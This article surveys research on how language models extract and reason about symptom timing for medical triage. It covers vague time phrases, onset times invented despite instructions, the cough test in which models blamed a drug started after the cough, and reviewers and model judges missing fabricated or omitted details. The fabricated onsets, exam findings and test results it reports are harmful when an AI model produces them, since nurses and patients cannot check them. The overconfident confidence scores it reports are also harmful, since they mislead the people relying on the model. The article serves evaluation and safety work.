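These surveys show how meaning shifts between events better than they show how much two people differ about the same event. A median or a fitted average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the people fully agreed and half fully disagreed. In triage, a patient's "recently" is just imprecise if everyone is unsure, but if people are split, a nurse and a patient can each be certain and mean different things.

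Kenneweg and colleagues also tested four language models on 3,300 questions. Average accuracy was 0.84 with explicit dates, 0.58 with relative expressions and 0.39 with vague ones. Part of the drop on vague expressions comes from the scoring. When people rate a phrase's fit at 0.75, a model gets 0.75 points for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", so even a perfect model would score below 1 on vague questions. The scoring doesn't explain the drop on relative expressions, since "yesterday" has a right answer. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones probably do better on relative times, but better models can't remove the vagueness of "a while ago".

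### Extracting onset and duration from clinical text

The clearest evidence that a model invents symptom onsets comes from a Dutch hospital. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5, a small open-source model, 236 emergency-department reports about acute abdominal pain. Its instructions were to label the onset of pain "acute" or "gradual" only if the report explicitly stated it, and "not reported" otherwise. Most reports called for "not reported", since only 63 of the study's 336 reports described the onset.

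Of the 16 signs and symptoms the model extracted, it did worst on this one. Its specificity, the share of reports without a given label in which the reader correctly left that label off, was 0.62 with a short prompt and 0.65 with a longer one. Two emergency physicians who read the same reports each reached 0.99.

The figure of 0.65 understates the problem because it averages the results for two labels, "acute" and "gradual", and a single invented onset is an error on only one of them. Adding the two error rates gives about 2 × 35%, or 70%, so the model probably supplied an onset in around seven out of ten reports that had none. Schipper and colleagues show two such reports and suggest that the model inferred the onset from the surrounding text. "Acute" is an unsupported detail when the report never described the onset, even though, as they correctly write, the model did not hallucinate features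 outside the permitted answers.

The physicians, by contrast, missed more of the onsets stated in the reports, with sensitivities of 0.69 and 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the model with the longer prompt. The model also had trouble with the course of symptoms. When a patient's pain changed from continuous to intermittent, the model recorded only one of the two patterns.

*Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (Luo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with an older model. Llama 2 reached an F1 score of 0.944 for onset on 85 patient histories. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items that the model finds, and 1 is perfect. Simpler prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.62. The prompt that scored 0.944 included sample histories with no onset in them and told the model to recheck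 its reasoning before answering. Without the recheck, the score was 0.769.

Luo and colleagues' task was also easier in one respect, because it asked for the patient's onset phrase, such as "several hours ago", whereas the Dutch model had to choose a category. A model that copies a phrase has less opportunity to add information, and a reader can search for the phrase in the source. It seems sensible to combine the two tasks by asking a model to quote the onset phrase first and choose a category only if it finds one. However, the studies differ in too many other ways, including language and model, to prove that this would work.

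People sometimes disagree about what a text implies even when it mentions a time. In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction* (2025), Wulcan, Jacques and colleagues had GPT-4o and five people with veterinary training read the records of 250 cats and decide whether each of six signs, such as vomiting, was current or "recently present". The researchers set no cut-off for "recent" because in early trials a cut-off made the model miss signs that came and went.

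GPT-4o disagreed with most of the human readers on 43 of 1,500 questions. In 32 of those, both cited the same passage but interpreted it differently, and the researchers traced 22 of the 32 to temporal ambiguity. One record described a cat that had been eating too much as of an earlier visit but was "eating less" after treatment. It was unclear whether the excessive appetite still counted as present, and the human readers also disagreed with each other about it.

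The five readers split on most of the difficult questions. In 35 of GPT-4o's 43 errors, at least one reader sided with the model against the majority. It would be harsh to call all of these model failures, since the majority answer is only a stand-in for the truth when the record is unclear. The model's consistency is more troubling. Across repeated runs at its most predictable setting, it agreed with itself at a Cohen's kappa of 0.98, while pairs of people averaged 0.80. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.) A developer who gets the same onset from five runs therefore can't conclude from this that the onset is clear.

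In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract 15,891 events from 52 hospital discharge summaries for admissions that involved a mental-health diagnosis. The model labelled each event with an exact date, an approximate date, "before admission" or "indeterminate". The researchers instructed it never to invent or guess a date. Reviewers working with psychiatric clinicians then found 608 timing errors, which affected only 3.8% of the events but 50 of the 52 summaries.

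In 175 of the errors, the model attached a date or date range to something that should have had none, such as tying a drug the patient already took at home to the day of admission. A model judge (a second language model used to check the first) missed 169 of these errors. They show that a model can add dates even when instructed not to guess them, but they all concerned earlier medication or demographic facts, so they don't show how often a model would invent an onset time for a symptom such as a numb arm.

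Zhang and colleagues also observe that the model turned hedged text into confident statements, but this applies to a separate group of 21 errors in which the content was wrong, not the date. Some of these resemble timing errors, such as when the model added "twice daily" to a drug although the note gave no dose schedule.

In the comparison of 11 models, handling time appeared to be a separate skill from copying content. MedGemma scored 4.98 out of 5 for both completeness and preserving the text's meaning, but only 2.67 for its time labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.83 or higher on all three measures. A developer who checks only whether a summary contains the right symptoms could therefore approve a model that gets their dates wrong. The scores come from the same model judge that missed most of the invented dates, so the true gap could be larger.

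The invention rates in these studies range from a few percent to about 70%, and much of the difference is probably due to the tasks. The Dutch model had to fill one field that was usually empty in the source, and it had two plausible answers available. Triage forms often have fields like this.

### From a wrong time to a wrong triage level

An invented onset time changes the triage level only if it falls on the other side of a cutoff from the true time, the rule or model that assigns the level relies on it, and no later step corrects it. In the Dutch study, about 81% of reports lacked an onset and the model filled in about 70% of those, so about 57% of all records would contain an onset that no doctor had written. It is much less clear how often these errors change the triage level.

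The same study contains evidence that poor onset labels can have little effect on prediction. Schipper and colleagues passed the extracted signs to a separate program that predicts appendicitis, and measured the chance that it ranks a random patient with appendicitis above a random patient without it. That chance was 0.911 when the language model extracted the signs using the longer prompt, and 0.917 or 0.924 when physicians extracted them.

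This is reassuring about appendicitis, but less so about triage. The program combined onset with 15 other signs, vital signs and intake data, so accurate information elsewhere could make up for a wrong onset label. The test also covered only 68 patients. A triage rule like the one in ALLMTS can depend on a single answer, so a false "gradual" instead of "sudden" could lower the triage level.

The way radiologists count the time between scans can change a patient's risk category. In *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction*, Rasromani, Kang and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists assign risk categories to 100 scan reports, using a guideline in which growth of 2.5 mm a year is a threshold. The radiologists disagreed in two cases because some counted the exact days between scans and others counted whole months.

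Suppose a cyst grew by 1.3 mm in the 192 days between October 27, 2017 and May 7, 2018. Its growth rate is 1.3 ÷ (192 ÷ 365), or about 2.47 mm a year, just under the threshold. If a radiologist rounds the interval to six months, the rate becomes 2.6 mm a year, just over it. The two dates come from a real report in the study, and one of the models calculated the interval as 222 days, which would lower the hypothetical cyst's rate to about 2.1 mm a year. Small errors matter here only because the case is close to the threshold, and two cases in 100 is a low rate. But the times patients give are much rougher than scan dates, so more of them could fall on either side of a threshold.

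A brief search in December 2026 found no experiment that changes only the timing in a triage message. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) comes fairly close, with tests that remove, delay or jumble parts of a case, but these changes affect other information along with the timing. A cleaner test would give a model the same message several times, changing only the symptom time to "this morning" or "a while ago", for example, or leaving it out. It would record both the onset the model extracts and the triage level it assigns, to separate mistakes in reading the message from mistakes in choosing the level.

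### Weighing the possible readings

A service can choose sensibly between the possible meanings of a vague time before the patient clarifies it. Suppose a woman writes, "My arm went numb a while ago, it's fine now." The service and its clinicians have agreed that an episode in the past week needs same-day assessment and that an older one can wait for a routine appointment. Suppose 30% of patients who write this mean the past week, and under-triage is 20 times as bad as over-triage. These numbers are invented.

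| Decision | Cost if it was in the past week (30%) | Cost if it was earlier (70%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine appointment | 20 | 0 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Same-day assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

The most likely reading is that the numbness happened more than a week ago. A system that applies the rule to this reading alone will give the woman a routine appointment, at an expected loss of 6. A system that weighs both readings will choose same-day assessment, at an expected loss of 0.7. The first system can therefore make the worse decision even when its reading matches what most patients mean.

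If *p* is the probability that she means the past week, same-day assessment is the better choice when:

20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. More generally, if under-triage is *r* times as bad as over-triage, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*). The invented 30% needn't be accurate, because same-day assessment would still be the better choice if only 10% of patients meant the past week.

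The ratio of harms is harder to defend, because nobody can measure exactly how much worse a missed TIA is than an unnecessary assessment, and each unnecessary assessment does more harm when there are many of them. If 1,000 people sent this message, the service would send 700 of them to same-day assessment unnecessarily. Still, with *p* at 30%, a routine appointment becomes the better choice only when the ratio falls below 7 to 3. Clinicians who think a missed TIA is at least three times as bad as an unnecessary assessment should therefore still choose same-day assessment.

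The 30% also needs a basis, and a language model's own estimate is a weak one, since nobody has shown that models can accurately estimate what patients mean by "a while ago" when they describe numbness. A service could instead phone a sample of patients who used the phrase and ask what date they meant. It could also ask the woman herself, which would be better than either decision in the table if she can answer and the delay is short.

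This works only if the service stores the uncertainty about timing. If the extraction step replaces "a while ago" with "more than a week ago", the rule receives a definite time and the calculation leaves out the 30% chance of a recent episode.

### Storing an uncertain time

*On the Creation of Object-Centric Event Logs from Patient Journeys* (Bala, Borak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts events from patients' accounts of long illnesses. It stores an uncertain time as a range of dates with a stated precision, and keeps the patient's own words with each fact. For example, "by early 2023" becomes January to March 2023, precise to the month. If a patient gives a duration without a starting date, the system keeps the duration in case the date turns up later.

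A triage record could follow the same pattern. Here are the woman's message and a clearer one, both sent on Tuesday, March 10, 2026.

| Field | "My arm went numb a while ago, it's fine now" | "My arm has been going numb on and off since Sunday" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words about time | "a while ago", "fine now" | "on and off since Sunday" |
| Message sent | March 10, 2026 | March 10, 2026 |
| Earliest start | Not stated | March 8, 2026 |
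| Latest start | March 10, 2026 | March 8, 2026 |
| Precision | Vague | Day |
| Suddenness | Not stated | Not stated |
| Length of each episode | Not stated | Not stated |
| Recurrence | Not stated | Yes |
| Still present | No | Comes and goes |

The message date lets a program convert "Sunday" correctly and keeps the phrase from going out of date, and the patient's words let a nurse check the conversion. A program can compare both ends of the range with a time limit. The second patient's numbness began within the past week on any reading, so the one-week rule applies. The woman's range falls on both sides of the limit, so the program must not treat her episode as old.

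Every field that depends on the patient has to allow "not stated" as a value separate from "no". Bala and colleagues make the same distinction for treatments, since a patient who says she never had an operation has given more information than one who doesn't mention it. The Dutch study shows that permitting the answer isn't enough to make a model use it. The wording of the instructions may also matter. Zhang and colleagues told their model to use "indeterminate" only after ruling out every other label. This makes sense for putting the events in a long hospital record in order, where an approximate position is better than none. In triage, it would encourage harmful guesses.

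A range can also mislead if later programs read only part of it. Bala and colleagues' system uses the first day of the range as the main timestamp and keeps the rest alongside it. A program that read only the timestamp would take "by early 2023" to mean January 1, 2023. The range may also be too narrow, because someone who was choking on water "by early 2023" could have started in 2022.

Facts with no usable time stay in the log but don't produce an event on the timeline. In a test with 280 synthetic patients, 956 of the 13,684 facts (7%) were left off the timeline because their times could not be resolved. That is a reasonable compromise for research on long illnesses, but a triage program that read only the timeline would miss the woman's numb arm.

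When a symptom's start time is known only as a range, the more cautious end of the range depends on the symptom. For a possible TIA, it is the latest possible start, because a recent episode is more dangerous. For a cough or a hoarse voice, it is usually the earliest possible start, because these symptoms become more worrying the longer they last. A developer therefore can't make the range safe by always using the same end, and someone with clinical knowledge has to choose for each symptom separately.

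## Stated times in the wrong order

A patient can state every relevant time and still get advice that contradicts the order of events. Suppose the man with the numb hand had written: "My right hand went numb on Sunday. On Monday I started a job on a packing line, and it's still clumsy." Repetitive work is a familiar cause of numb hands, so a model may well attribute the numbness to the job and suggest a routine appointment. But the numbness came first, so the job can't have caused it, and a stroke is still possible. The model may make this mistake even if it recorded both days correctly. This is an error of causal or temporal inference, the kind that accounted for most of the hallucinations physicians audited for Kim and colleagues.

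### The cough test

Polevikov (2026), in *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs*, recounts a real example from Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician. Farag prompted each model to act as a lung specialist. In the vignette, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. She forgot to mention the cough at a routine checkup, where her doctor happened to find high blood pressure and prescribed enalapril. Each model had to find what triggered the cough and ask for clarification until it was confident.

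Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug well known for causing a dry cough. It can't have triggered this cough, because the woman already had it when she forgot to mention it. Farag's answer was silent reflux, in which stomach contents irritate the throat without causing heartburn.

In September 2025, Farag gave the prompt to eight models. All eight attributed the cough to enalapril without first asking a question. Some gave the same answer even when he told them to write out a timeline and argue the opposing case. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "the cough began before she ever took the first dose" but still named the drug as the cause. Some models advised stopping enalapril, which would have left the woman's blood pressure untreated.

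Farag repeated the test in March 2026 with 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time. Eleven models, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, were always wrong. Grok 4.20 (beta) had mixed results. It starts several copies of itself, called agents, which take different roles and debate the case. According to Farag, it succeeded when an agent checked the timeline before the group settled on an answer, but most of the time none did.

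Polevikov gives the number of runs only for Grok (40), so "always" could mean three runs or thirty for the other 12 models. For Grok, he reports success rates of 0% for debates under 25 seconds, 2.5% for those under 33 seconds and 97.5% for longer ones. These can't all be success rates from 40 runs, because a 2.5% rate requires at least 40 debates under 33 seconds, which would leave none for the longer group. Longer debates may still have succeeded more often, but the figures don't show by how much.

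This was an informal test of one vignette, so it can't show how often models make the error in triage. The expected answer is also debatable, since asthma can cause a cough. But enalapril is wrong whatever caused the cough, and so many models chose it that the result is hard to dismiss as chance. Models released since March may do better.

### Why the familiar cause wins

An older experiment supports Farag's explanation that a well-known pattern outweighed the stated sequence. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) describes a test in which a model answered questions about cause and effect in short stories. The model was right more than 90% of the time when a story agreed with what it had learned in training, but significantly less often when the story contradicted that knowledge, even if the model reasoned step by step.

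Only about 5% of the causal relations in the database behind the stories involved such conflicts. A model that ignored the story and answered from memory could therefore be right about 95% of the time on a random sample of these relations. A triage test made up of typical cases could hide the same weakness.

*CLIR-Bench* (2026) tested for this problem in series of clinical measurements. Models often gave the same answer after researchers edited the measurements that determined the correct one, and sometimes changed their answer after edits to irrelevant measurements. The models may have relied on typical clinical patterns, but they may also have been responding to patterns in the answer options.

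The error also occurs outside medicine. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in cloud computing, gives the example of a model that blamed a database backup begun at 12:20 for problems that started at 12:15. A program that has both timestamps can catch this mistake by comparing them.

### Sorting events that have dates

The same models can be very good at putting events in order. In the December 2025 study that introduced AI-MASLD, Shen and colleagues included four cases in which a patient describes events out of order and the model has to list them chronologically. One patient first mentions a headache, then remembers that his right eye went blurry last Tuesday, his hand was weak on Friday morning, and he felt dizzy the Monday before.

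GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Max got perfect grades on all four cases. DeepSeek 3.1 also got the order right but lost one point per case for unnecessary explanation. The models did best on this skill of the five in the study.

The cases were easy in one respect, because nearly every event came with a time, such as "last Tuesday" or "two months ago". Two of the four patients ended by stating the correct order. The other two mentioned their earliest symptom last, and the models still moved it to the front, so the models weren't merely copying the patient's order.

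*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested whether models could sort historical events, after confirming that they could give each event's date. GPT-4.1 sorted every pair correctly, but only 45% of lists of five events and no lists of 20. GPT-5 made no mistakes at any length when it ran at medium or high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before answering. At low effort, it still got worse as the lists grew. A developer who chooses a low setting to save time or money may therefore get more sorting mistakes on longer lists.

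*CRAFT* (2026), which introduces a test set of 5,347 reports of reactions to COVID-19 vaccines, notes that clinical narratives rarely give explicit times for the events they describe.

### The June 2026 stress test

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) extended AI-MASLD to 240 invented cases and seven models. Each case had a clean version and a disturbed one, with 40 cases for each kind of disturbance.

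| Disturbance | What changed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Irrelevant details added | Metabolic index |
| Everyday wording | Urgent signs described in a patient's language | Flip rate |
| Contradiction | Patient's account conflicts with the clinical findings | Flip rate |
| Emotion | Frightened or desperate language added | Metabolic index |
| Time order | Events told out of sequence | Metabolic index |
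| Background | Patient's sex, age or place of residence changed | Fairness index |

The metabolic index, named after the study's comparison with liver disease, rewards short and complete answers:

Metabolic index = recall × purity ÷ log₁₀(number of tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of the important facts that the model reported, and purity is the share of its reported facts that were on the answer key. The flip rate is the share of cases the model judged correctly in the clean version but incorrectly in the disturbed version, out of all those it judged correctly in the clean version. The article defines the fairness index as an average similarity in recall, but the published values match the share of the 40 pairs in which recall differed by no more than 0.2.

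On clean noise cases, all seven models had an average recall between 0.925 and 0.950. They differed far more on the disturbed versions.

| Model | Index, time order | Index, noise | Flips under contradiction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.82 | 4.98 | 9 of 33 | 0.825 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.49 | 4.53 | 4 of 39 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.29 | 4.01 | 6 of 40 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek | 4.14 | 4.76 | 2 of 34 | 0.900 |
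| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 2.94 | 1.06 | 2 of 38 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 1.17 | 9 of 33 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.64 | 14 of 28 | 0.675 |

The index values are useful only for comparing models. Under the printed formula, even a perfect answer one token long would score 1 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or about 3.3, so the published values must include some scaling that the article doesn't explain.

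In the sample time-order case, the clean version lists palpitations two weeks ago, breathlessness on exertion three days ago, and waking up gasping last night. In the disturbed version, the patient gives the same events and times in reverse order. The four large models scored close together on these cases, which fits the good results from December. But the index has no separate term for order, so a low score doesn't prove that a model got the sequence wrong. Qwen3-8B also scored poorly on noise and emotion, so its 0.63 probably reflects a general difficulty with extracting facts concisely.

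Medical fine-tuning (further training on medical text) made Qwen3-8B worse on most measures. The clearest decline came when the model was contradicted: the fine-tuned version abandoned half of its correct judgments. Its time-order score fell from 0.63 to 0.55, which could be chance given how much scores varied between cases. Its score on emotional stories rose from 0.05 to 0.27. These results come from one small model and one mix of training data, so they don't prove that medical fine-tuning is generally harmful, but they are a reason to retest a model after fine-tuning.

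Shen and colleagues also argue that the compressed model's low flip rate is falsely reassuring, because the model extracted so little that nothing could disturb it. This is doubtful, because the model kept 36 of its 38 correct judgments under contradiction, which would be difficult without the relevant facts. Its low index could come partly from long answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the outputs, and its grades agreed well with those of two clinicians on a sample. All the cases came from clinicians at one institution, and the models date from January 2026 or earlier.

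### Stories without dates

People often describe events out of order. A patient might write, "I have a terrible headache. I'd hit my head before it started." A model that assumes events happened in the order they were written would put the headache before the injury and could miss a sign of bleeding in the skull.

Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 360 passages, mostly written as personal stories. Only 22 of them mention a year or a day of the month. Five models received each passage with a list of its events and had to say how every pair of events related in time, choosing from 13 relations such as "before", "during" and "overlaps".

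The models left many pairs without a usable answer, mainly because they wrote table rows of the wrong length. That problem has little to do with triage, so the pairs they did answer are more informative. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 75.3% of these right, while answering "before" every time would have scored 59.4% on the same pairs. GPT-6-Luna got 72.8% right, compared with 62.0% for always answering "before". Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.7-Flash did slightly worse than they would have by always answering "before", and Mistral-Nemo produced almost no usable answers.

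Even the two best models had trouble with flashbacks. When one event clearly preceded the other, DeepSeek was right at least 90% of the time if either the story or the event list followed the true order. When both presented the later event first, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 73.9%, and GPT-6-Luna's was 71.1%. A triage system could accidentally create this situation by extracting symptoms in the order the patient mentions them and then asking a model to build a timeline from the list.

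The models almost never recognized partial overlap, in which one event begins before another and ends during it. Symptoms often overlap this way, as when leg pain from a clot is still present when breathlessness starts. But partial overlaps made up only 2.5% of the pairs, so this result is a rough estimate.

Sakhawat and colleagues haven't measured how well people do on the passages, and they acknowledge some errors in their answer key. They used inexpensive models (the whole test cost under $9), and stronger models may do better.

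### Wrong inference or lost contact with the text

A model that gets a sequence wrong may have drawn a bad conclusion from the right facts or stopped using the facts it was given. In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these errors by using 1,200 questions without a story. The questions give relations such as "A after C, B during C" and ask something like "Is A after B?" The model has to write out each step, and a program checks every step against the relations that the given facts allow.

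Among failures with readable output, most of the strong models' errors were wrong inferences, which made up 96.1% of failures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89.3% for GPT-5-mini. Hallucinated events or relations made up 0% and 1.7%, respectively, compared with 16.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 32.4% for a small model derived from it.

Even these percentages may overstate how often the models depart from the text. The published example of a hallucination by GPT-5-mini includes the step "Cs less_than Gs". This step uses unauthorized notation but doesn't invent an event. It appears to mean that C started before G, since the prompt uses "Cs" for the start of event C.

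Performance declined as the questions grew from three events to 16. GPT-5-mini answered 93.5% of the easiest questions and 72.5% of the hardest correctly with entirely valid steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 75.5% of the hardest questions, and reached the right answer with at least one invalid step for another 22%. Its score on the hardest questions would have been 97.5% if only final answers were graded.

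In the passages by Sakhawat and colleagues, by contrast, the models' main difficulty was identifying the relations in the prose. A model that correctly places A before B and B before C but gets the order of A and C wrong has failed to combine facts it already had. Such failures made up only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events two or more sentences apart, and a smaller share for the other models. A patient's message is much closer to these passages than to a list of formal relations, so misreading is probably the more common risk at intake. The cough test shows that a model can also read the order correctly and then draw a conclusion that contradicts it.

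### Which timing tasks are largely solved

| Task | Models tested | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a few events that each have a stated time | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek 3.1 | Largely solved |
| Sort long lists of known historical events | GPT-5 | Solved at medium or high reasoning effort |
| Combine explicit relations between events | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini | Mostly reliable for three events, with more faulty steps as events are added |
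| Order undated events told in flashback | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna | Not solved |
| Recognize partly overlapping events | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen3.7-Flash | Not solved |
| Reject a familiar cause that came after the symptom | The 13 models in the March 2026 cough test | Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistently right, on one vignette |

A model's success at sorting dates is weak evidence that it will use their order when it chooses a cause or a triage level. For the man on the packing line, a model could correctly place the numbness on Sunday and the new job on Monday, and still tell him that the job caused the numbness.

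## Why users and reviewers miss these errors

If a triage tool attributes the man's numb hand to the packing job, he may accept the explanation because it sounds plausible, even though he knows the numbness began before the job. A nurse who reads only the tool's summary may not know the order of events.

### Inventions that sound normal

Reviewers catch many errors that look wrong. The review *For the record*, which covers voice tools for clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's inventions are harder to spot than misheard words because they usually fit the sentence, while a misheard word often makes no sense in it.

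*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists the errors that reviewers found when a GPT model summarized emergency visits from partly redacted notes. In 15 errors, the model filled in redacted text, for example with "headache". In 11 it invented follow-up arrangements, and in seven it invented advice about when to return to the hospital. Emergency doctors routinely give such advice, so a reader would have little reason to doubt it.

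An invented reason for a real event is even harder to notice. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives the example of a model that attributed an increase in a simulated patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". The dose was actually increased because the patient tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet done the repeat blood test that could have shown worsening. A clinician discovered the error by going back to the full record.

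*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mentions an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft notes from a consultation. Two of them included a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. Someone who remembers that the consultation was by phone can catch this, but the findings themselves look like any others. A summary of the message about the numb hand could likewise include "grip strength normal", which would reassure a nurse although nobody had tested the patient's grip.

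### A right level with an unsupported explanation

A tool can also choose the correct triage level and justify it with details it made up. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) scored the level and the explanation separately. Their 78 cases came from 39 vignettes, each presented once with symptoms only and once with vital signs, examination findings and test results added. Four small open models answered all the cases, and the researchers took ChatGPT Health's answers from an earlier study. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then checked whether each explanation introduced any clinical detail that was not in the patient's message.

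ChatGPT Health had the highest accuracy of the five systems, at 84.6% (66 of 78 cases), though in 34 of the 78 cases either of two neighboring levels counted as correct. It also had the most explanations with unsupported details, at 69.2% (54 cases). So in at least 42 cases the level was right but the judge flagged the explanation, and a test of accuracy alone would count all of these as successes.

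Both of the article's sample errors come from Mistral 7B, another of the five systems. In the first, a 29-year-old man wrote that he felt fine and had just had routine blood tests. He gave no results, but the reply discussed his "elevated INR" (INR measures how slowly blood clots) and said he might have a liver problem. He might well assume that the reply was based on his test results and repeat the finding to his doctor.

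In the second, a man caring for a six-week-old baby described crying, feeling overwhelmed and having frightening thoughts of taking a handful of pills. The reply suggested postpartum depression or anxiety and mentioned hormonal changes. Marimuthu and colleagues call this diagnosis biologically impossible, which is too strong, since doctors recognize depression in new fathers and the man had mentioned the baby. More dangerously, the reply never referred to the pills.

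Marimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is deliberately strict and can flag reasonable inferences and warnings about how symptoms may develop. If a tool told the man with the numb hand in the second example that he might be having a stroke and could become weaker, the judge might flag both statements, although both belong in good advice. The researchers also write that a single model can't reliably catch every fabrication, and they don't report how often people agreed with the judge's verdicts.

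The 69.2% is therefore the share of explanations that a small model flagged as going beyond the patient's message, not the share that contained a falsehood. It still shows that a correct triage level doesn't guarantee a supported explanation, because even if half of the 54 flags were mistaken, at least 15 cases would have a correct level and an unsupported detail.

The judge flagged 89.7% of ChatGPT Health's explanations when the prompt included clinical data and 48.7% when it included only symptoms. The lower figure is more relevant to a chatbot that receives only symptoms. Marimuthu and colleagues think the models elaborated on the extra data instead of reasoning from it. But they describe the check as a comparison with the patient's message, so the judge may also have flagged some genuine test results.

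When the researchers limited Gemma 2 9B's explanations to two or three sentences, the share without a flag rose from 43.6% to 74.4%, and the model's accuracy fell by only 3.9 percentage points. The same limit lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's accuracy by 20.5 points, so shortening explanations isn't a safe fix for every model.

### Missing facts leave nothing to check

Omissions seem to be more common than hallucinations in AI-written notes. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 summary sentences, in which clinicians found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, patients' reported symptoms are among the items AI scribes omit most often.

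Readers can easily miss an omission because there is no sentence about the missing detail for them to question. A summary that leaves out the man's clumsy hand can still look complete and careful.

Fox and colleagues showed that model judges have the same difficulty. They checked notes against consultation transcripts, then made a flawed copy of each note. A fact was missing from 293 copies, and 202 contained an added or altered one. A judge scoring at random would rate the flawed copy below the clean one half the time, counting ties as half.

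Eight versions of the judge scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. Results were worse without a clean copy for comparison, which the judge doesn't have in real use. The best of the judges that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete notes, which is little better than chance.

Rewording the prompts and taking repeated votes didn't solve the problem of missed omissions. It helped more to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions. All eight judges used the same GPT-family model without extended reasoning, so other settings may do better, though two of the designs showed the same gap with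 a Gemini model.

Even clinicians disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that a detection program had found in hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of these meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. A pipeline of model judges also flagged 250 possible omissions, and both clinicians confirmed 17 of those.

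People may miss false statements about as often as they miss omissions. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The particular difficulty with omissions may be limited to model judges, while human reviewers miss most errors of both kinds.

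### Readers who can't compare

To recognize an invented onset, a reader needs the patient's own words or knowledge of when the symptom really began.

| Reader | Has the patient's words | Knows the true onset |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Yes | Usually, at least roughly |
| A nurse with only the summary | No | No |
| A nurse with the summary and the message | Yes | Only if the message states it |
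| A model judge | If the developer supplies them | Only if the message states it |

The patient often never sees the extracted record, and the nurse who does may have no way to check it. *Using large language model to guide patients* describes patients who ask for an antiviral against COVID-19 without saying when their symptoms began, which makes it hard for the physician to tell whether they qualify. If a model added "two days ago" to the summary of such a request, a physician who saw only the summary would think the onset date was known. A physician who also saw the message could notice that the patient gave no date, but still wouldn't know the right one.

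Some clinicians trust notes they can't check. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* mentions a physician who assumed the scribe was accurate even for visits in languages the physician didn't speak.

Readers who have the source can still miss errors if they don't use it well. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians had the source, the summary, and software that flagged possible hallucinations and omissions, but they left 44% of the hallucinated sentences unchanged.

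### Stated confidence

A reader who can't check a detail may look for other signs that the model is reliable, such as its stated confidence. Marimuthu and colleagues asked each system for a confidence score from 0 to 100% and subtracted the system's accuracy from its average score. The average confidence in the third column is that difference plus the accuracy.

| System | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap in points |
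|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 84.6% | 81.9% | −2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5% | 77.9% | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 81.3% | +8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 77.4% | +18.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.0% | 81.2% | +31.2 |

All five systems had an average confidence of about 80%, whether they were right 85% of the time or 50%. Someone who reads "80% confident" therefore learns very little about how accurate the system is.

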